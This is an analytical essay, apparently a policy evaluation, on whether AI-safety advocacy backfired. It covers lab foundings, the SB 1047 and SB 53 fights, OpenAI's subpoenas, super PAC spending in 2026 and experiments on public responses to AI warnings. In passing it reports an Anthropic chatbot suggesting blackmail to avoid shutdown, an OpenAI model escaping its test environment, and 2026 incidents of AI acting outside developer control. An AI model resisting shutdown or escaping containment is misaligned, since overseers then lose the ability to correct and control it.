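OpenAI would probably not have been founded in 2015 without the fear of what Google might do with AI. Commercial money is a poor explanation, because the founders made it a nonprofit with no duty to earn a return, and its researchers could have earned more elsewhere. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while the founding team's salaries were $275,000 plus some stock. But the same salary offers suggest that, without OpenAI, its researchers would have been working on AI at Google or Facebook.

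Some people who worried about AI disapproved of the new lab. In January 2016, someone warned Musk by email that OpenAI's plan to share its research might increase the danger, and linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. In 2017, too late to have caused the founding, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. The grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that Musk had wanted to announce at the start.

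The effect on OpenAI's character partly faded. In late 2015, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. After Musk left in 2018, OpenAI needed money quickly, so it formed a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In a small example of putting the lab ahead of calls for rules, Altman suggested by email that they hold back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed.

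### Anthropic

Anthropic began in 2021, when about 15 engineers and scientists left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Five unnamed people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and others had asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. The group that left planned to build AI under much tighter controls.

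In this case advocates may not have needed to persuade anyone, because some of the founders already shared their views. But ambition would also explain the events, since people who want to run a lab might well try to remove its head and then start their own. Emails from before the split could help distinguish the two explanations, as they do for OpenAI.

Money from the movement also helped. Landau-Taylor points out that Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a leading donor to effective altruism. Amazon and Google later invested a combined $6 billion, so commercial money came to matter far more.

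The case that Anthropic's founding sped up AI is weaker than the case that DeepMind's did. Amodei had already led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, one of the most advanced language models of its day, so the founders were at the frontier before they left. Anthropic added a competitor but took skilled people from an existing one. Its founding also depended on OpenAI's, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence against advocates.

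### How much sooner AI arrived

Even if warnings helped to create a lab, process tracing cannot show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* explains that the method can establish how and why a cause produced an effect, but cannot estimate the net effect. Befani and Mayne likewise describe their aim in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* as raising confidence that a project had an impact, without measuring how large the impact was.

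There are signs of some acceleration. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. But Google was already working on similar technology, and the breakthrough that set off the bidding for Hinton came from a university. Advancing one lab by two years would therefore have advanced the whole field by less than two years.

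Safety also depends on more than how soon superintelligent AI arrives. If Google would have built it anyway, a more careful rival might have reduced the danger, as Altman's first email seemed to hope, but the rival increased the danger if it mainly made Google hurry. The founding emails show what Altman and Musk intended, but not which of these happened.

### Who gains from exaggerating

Most witnesses have a reason to slant their accounts. Teles and Schmitt write that advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance", since donors pay for influence. When the result is bad, the incentive reverses, and a group that claimed to have shaped the debate may now say it was only one of many influences. Asking other groups only partly solves the problem. Teles and Schmitt warn that groups competing for the same grants may be too harsh, while leaders who are friends may be too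 generous.

Opponents have the opposite bias, because a powerful enemy makes a better story. Landau-Taylor asks who has accelerated AI more than the people who want to slow it down, though Google and Microsoft are obvious candidates. Thiel went further in a 2025 lecture, saying that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings described by Gizmodo. He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose introduction had led Thiel to invest in DeepMind.

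An admission deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. When the Palladium essay appeared on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, an organiser from the campaign group PauseAI objected to its account of the group but called its history of the movement "generally factually accurate". This gives the essay's history some support, but the organiser added no new evidence about how the labs began, and Tallinn's correction suggests that at least one detail was wrong.

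Assessors can guard against both biases by applying the same standard of evidence to credit and blame. If a group says it helped pass a law because a senator's aide read its report, it should accept some responsibility for a lab whose founders met at its conference. A critic who blames the group for the lab on that evidence should also give it some credit for the law.

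## Political backlash against advocates and their funders

Since 2023, critics have repeatedly attacked the people who campaign for AI rules and the donors who fund them. Such an attack is a backfire only if governance work provoked it and it either changed policy or left advocates less able to influence policy. Provocation is usually easier to test, because people who attack a group tend to explain what it did to annoy them. The attack's effect is harder to test, because politicians who attack advocates often already wanted the policy change.

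### Complaints about money and influence

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Fellowship. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Ethics specialists objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

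The people in the Politico story mostly disputed what the facts meant. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document supports only a mild version of the charge. Federal law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and other groups do it too.

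One episode looks like an avoidable mistake. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND emailed a licensing proposal to several people in another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. Think tanks routinely circulate drafts, but once a reporter had the email, the request for secrecy made this one look like a plot.

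No policy clearly changed because of the story. Horizon still places fellows in Congress, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law, but Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023 or 2024. The lasting effect was probably on reputation, because the story gave later critics a single account of the donors, the fellows and the links to AI companies.

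The next attack was more partisan. On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people doing political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz complained that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied officials. The Centre was also about to host a conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. These activities are all ordinary governance work, so the first link holds.

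Cruz's legal argument was less clear. In his letter, he calls the Centre a foreign agent in one place and the principal behind a foreign agent in another. He offers no evidence that the British government directed or paid for the Centre's American work. The Centre told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). In February 2025, a new attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution unlikely.

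The second link fails because the Republican platform had promised to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI in July 2024, four months before Cruz's letter. Cruz wanted the order gone, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Much of the letter is about European regulation and what Cruz regarded as censorship, so he had enough reason to oppose the order without the Centre.

By November 2025, the critics included David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest.

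The sum is believable, given how much Open Philanthropy alone had spent on AI. But Sacks treated all of it as a publicity budget, even though some of it funded research on the risks.

Sacks was also in a position to act on it. A month later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The donors gave Sacks a way to promote this policy, but Roytburg points out that Sacks had long wanted light regulation, so he would probably have favoured the order even if none of these groups had existed.

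### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can make advocacy expensive by subpoenaing its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it in 2025. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. One recipient was Encode, a group with three full-time staff that was working on SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home at dinner time while legislators were still debating the bill.

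Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Kwon then published the subpoena's nine requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #15* (2025) reproduces. Six of the nine mention Musk, which fits Kwon's account. But one covers all of Encode's funding sources, with dates and amounts, and another covers all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Kwon said asking for "all" documents was standard and that lawyers would negotiate it down. Even so, asking about Musk's role in the bill would have been enough for the purpose he gave.

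Opposition to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company better explains which groups received subpoenas. Michael Page, a litigator who used to work at OpenAI, noted that three other groups with subpoenas had filed no brief in the Musk case. All three, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. One was The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, also received a personal subpoena. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Johnston described it as a demand for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. His subpoena does not mention SB 53. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups, but anyone can check his point against the briefs. The restructuring campaign probably provoked the subpoenas more than the work on legislation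 did, although at least two of them covered AI bills.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never answered its objection. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company. The subpoenas mainly caused legal work and stress at very small organisations. People inside AI companies may also have become warier of talking to groups whose messages OpenAI might obtain. An evaluator could add up the legal fees but would struggle to estimate how many conversations this wariness prevented.

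### California's SB 1047

The biggest fight was over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Encode co-sponsored it with the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, so it would have affected only a few developers. They would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or threatened public safety.

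OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. They said it would drive developers out of the state and discourage companies from releasing models openly, and some said it would help China. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

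In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was probably not the deciding reason, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of developers.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act (New York) |
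|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

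The missing duties were among those companies had disliked most, so industry opposition probably weakened the law. However, SB 53 might not exist without SB 1047. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend better rules, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. New York's law was also weakened. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got a stronger version of the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, and Hochul cut it back to resemble SB 53 before signing it.

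SB 1047 did not backfire if the aim was to get safety rules into California law. The state passed a weaker law a year later, when the most likely alternative was no law at all. Any damage would have to come from the reaction outside California.

### Whether SB 1047 provoked the industry

In August 2025, 11 months after the veto of SB 1047, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. There is some reason to think the bill prompted this. Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill and then became one of the super PAC's main funders. OpenAI, in its letter against the bill, had called for federal rules instead of differing state laws, and Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest target was Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law.

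But a strong rival explanation is that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to repeat for AI a method that had apparently just worked for crypto. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that it would back politicians who supported new technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back. The firm was also a major donor to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. When Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the crypto industry, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach.

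The timing doesn't fit SB 1047 very well either, because the bill had already been vetoed and no longer threatened the industry. By August 2025, the industry had more recent concerns. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, SB 53 was advancing in California, and the US Senate had just refused to block state AI laws.

A large AI super PAC would therefore probably have appeared before the 2026 elections even if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. The charge is more convincing against the state safety bills as a group. They gave the industry something to organise against, and Leading the Future probably would not have spent millions against Bores if he had not worked on one of them.

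### The attempt to override state laws

Preemption could have done advocates much more harm than election spending, because one federal law could have cancelled everything they had won in the states. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). When that failed too, Trump signed his December executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

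Safety advocates were only one cause of this push for preemption. Its supporters complained about the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and covered subjects such as faked images and the use of AI in hiring. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. Congress would probably have faced demands for preemption even without SB 1047, though the bill was a prominent example for supporters of preemption.

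The demands then became more modest. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, so an executive order is a much weaker threat than an act of Congress.

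### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later.

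By October 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future was having trouble raising money. It reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and an aide to Ron Conway, another founding donor, said Conway regretted giving. These details come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in Transformer, a newsletter that openly favours stronger AI rules. The filings and the withdrawn donation are matters of record, but the article's claim that the group was in "dire straits" is more debatable, since the group still had over $20 million.

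The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of official filings for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Stan's figures add up to slightly more, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Late filings or different ways of counting affiliated groups could explain a gap this small.

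Bores lost, although his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him but gained little else from the result, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The spending may still have made legislators elsewhere more cautious about writing AI bills, an effect that election results would not show.

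Press reports give very different totals for the elections, largely because they count different things. The largest total, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes the crypto industry.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | All crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs only, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, using White's tracker |
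| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future and affiliates, up to mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |

These figures are roughly consistent. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, which leaves about $80 million of the combined total for AI. Crypto spending also explains why White reported that nearly three quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, while Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. One crypto campaign, against Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate, cost $64 million.

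Leading the Future's own accounts are harder to follow. It started with $100 million and spent far less than that, yet estimates of what remained in October range from just over $20 million to $34 million. Brockman's withdrawal explains some of the difference. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

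Groups that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future, which had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. About $5 million to $7 million of that went to the general election, leaving $21 million to $24 million for the primaries. The Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, so Public First must have spent $27 million to $30 million. Newer groups on Public First's side added several million more in the autumn.

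In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In a North Carolina House race, Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI regulation, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost the general election.

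Democrats did well almost everywhere, winning Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas as well as South Carolina, so the losses of AI-backed Republicans are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most Republicans with support from either AI camp lost. Public First, for example, spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November to the Democratic incumbent. In Colorado, Public First opposed a Republican incumbent who lost, but many Republicans it had not opposed also lost that night.

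A better test would compare similar candidates of the same party in similar seats, some with AI money and some without. Even that would be difficult, because these groups choose whom to support. A super PAC's record depends heavily on whether it backs near-certain winners or struggling candidates, whatever effect its money has. The results show that Leading the Future's money couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it moved any votes.

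### Anthropic's money

Pro-safety funding created a new problem for advocates because Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, a company that AI rules would bind. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Given the condition on Anthropic's donation, it is inaccurate to say that the company paid for the campaign for Bores, but its money can still cover other costs and free up other donations for elections.

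In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and argued that it might even create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. If advocates depend on Anthropic to defend them at elections, they may find it awkward to oppose the company's bill. Bores, whom Public First had spent heavily to support, criticised the draft anyway.

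In 2023, Politico criticized a charity with ties to AI companies. In 2026, one of those companies was a leading backer of Public First, the main pro-safety network. The backlash contributed to this, because Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future.

### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. By 4 December, there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

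- **FRONTIER Act.** This is Trahan's revised bill and the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

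None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from June, when the Obernolte-Trahan draft included three years of preemption, but it may make the bills harder to pass. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

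Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also describe the MONITOR Act as effectively codifying the administration's current practice. The administration spent 2025 attacking state AI laws, but it is now demanding outside audits, one of the duties that SB 53 left out.

### Which costs lasted

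The threat of preemption has receded the most. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but by the end of 2026 the leading bills left preemption out. White House policy no longer reflects the hostility that Sacks expressed. Leading the Future still has money, but it lost its most important general election race and some of its donors.

Advocates deserve little of the credit for the change. Hashim and Irwin attribute it mainly to a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, and to the public reaction. Sledge emphasises anger about data centres and jobs. Earlier advocacy may have helped by producing laws and draft bills that legislators could build on, but without the incidents the attempts at preemption might well have continued.

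Other harms have lasted. California and New York still have weaker laws than their sponsors first proposed. Small nonprofits have lost time and money to legal demands, and some of their sources may have stopped talking to them. The pro-safety side now has to raise tens of millions of dollars for each election, some of which might otherwise have paid for research or staff. Transformer expects AI-related election spending in 2028 to far exceed the 2026 totals.

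An evaluation that ended in December 2025 would have missed most of the improvement. Over the previous five months, the industry had launched a $100 million super PAC, OpenAI's subpoenas had become public, Sacks had attacked the field's main donor, and Trump had signed an order against state AI laws. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded that governance work would not survive the reaction it had provoked. They would probably have expected the super PAC to spend the full $100 million, but it had spent less than half of that by mid-October. They would also have underestimated how much its opponents could raise.

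The evaluator could not have foreseen the incidents of 2026, but could have reported that the second link was still largely untested, because Leading the Future had not yet fought a general election and no court had ruled on the executive order. The more favourable picture in December 2026 is also provisional, because none of the three bills has passed and the White House could change its policy again without congressional approval.

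## Whether warnings about AI turn the public away

Politicians, companies and donors led the backlash against AI governance work, but advocates also need voters' support. Critics say that warnings about catastrophic AI could turn voters away in three ways. People might find the warnings so frightening or far-fetched that they reject them and worry less than before. They might worry so much about extinction that they neglect the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Or they might come to see AI safety as one party's cause, so that the other party's supporters oppose it out of loyalty.

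### The backfire effect in psychology

In psychology, a backfire effect occurs when evidence against a belief makes someone hold it more strongly. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea famous. In autumn 2005, the two political scientists gave 130 students a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives, 64 per cent of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. Among everyone else, agreement was 13 per cent with the correction and 22 per cent without it.

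Only 33 of the students were conservatives. When Nyhan and Reifler tried a simpler version in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A correction about Bush's tax cuts did backfire in that round, but one about stem cell research did not.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Corrections changed conservatives' beliefs on 83 per cent of issues and liberals' on 85 per cent, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). An earlier draft, which Poynter (2016) described, had found a backfire on one of 36 issues, which was again Iraq's weapons.

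Nyhan now agrees that such effects are "extremely rare in practice". Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, argues that the fading of corrections is a bigger problem. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level.

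Warnings about AI are more like climate campaigns than corrections, because they make predictions and usually ask people to support a policy. Some researchers have found that climate messages hardened right-wing opposition, but *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* points out that poor measurement, or participants guessing what the researchers wanted, could produce the same result. Experiments that test messages about AI provide better evidence.

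### Experiments with warnings about AI

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

Readers of the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low, the opposite of what we would expect if fear made people reject the message. Nine per cent of them gave the highest of the seven ratings, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

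Johanna advises caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone also had only one article, so something other than the tone may explain the differences. Campaigners should still be concerned that readers found the frightening article less credible.

Alarming online videos attract viewers whether or not they are credible. The YouTube creator Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. Viewers who later feel misled may distrust the next warning, an effect that view counts do not measure.

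The best evidence for avoiding talk of extinction comes from a ranking exercise in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

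Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from a ranking of six themes that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. But the lowest-ranked theme could still persuade people, and the study had no control group to show whether any message put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that reminders of death make people defensive. In a similar test in 2005, Nyhan and Reifler asked some of their students to write about their own deaths and found no significant effect on what they believed about Iraq, although that was a small experiment on another subject.

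If extinction messages are merely weaker than messages about jobs, campaigners can use both. Engagious, the consultancy that published *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), tested a combination in focus groups in July and August 2026. It found that one story worked with both conservatives and liberals, starting with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moving on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ending with future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and these had no control group either.

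People may also accept a warning without changing how they use AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which about half of 993 people received information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools weaken mathematical reasoning in the long run. The information changed their beliefs and increased their support for collective restrictions, but they wanted the tools just as much as before. The growing use of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that the public has rejected warnings about AI.

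### A survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligent AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

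This is weak evidence about the wider public, because the people most likely to dislike such a talk probably did not attend. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

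People who disliked the talk may also have skipped the second survey. About 180 people attended, and the results cover the 89 who answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first. If the estimates of those 40 had fallen by an average of 14 points, the average change among all 129 would have been about zero. Nobody knows why they didn't answer the second survey, though most of them probably forgot or left early.

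The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to please the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. It also measured opinions within minutes of the event, and changes in opinion often fade. A better test would be to send a recording of the event to a random half of a representative sample, then question everyone in the sample a month later.

### Attention to present harms

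The claim that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms has had a much better test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

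Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Because that question mixed two ideas, participants in the second experiment rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions.

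As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
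|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significance of the impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this fall, but it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements.

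In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. A few alarming headlines did not make them overlook immediate harms such as bias and lost jobs.

However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Some members of the public also see attention as limited. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement for their reasons. The most common reason, which 36 per cent mentioned, was that other problems mattered more.

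There is less evidence about institutions, but it also suggests that talk of extinction does not distract from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to current harms has not fallen as discussion of extinction has grown, and in some cases has risen. State legislatures fit this pattern, since most of their roughly 1,000 AI bills in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophe. However, both kinds of attention could have grown because AI became more important, and work on current harms might have grown faster without the competition. Whether AI safety took money from research on problems such as biased algorithms depends on what donors such as Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. It took none if they would have spent the money on malaria.

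### Opinion by party

American voters disagree about AI much less than they do about most political subjects. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that a larger share of Republicans than Democrats had been more concerned than excited since 2021. By June 2025 the shares were almost equal, at 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats. The gap closed during the years when warnings about AI became prominent.

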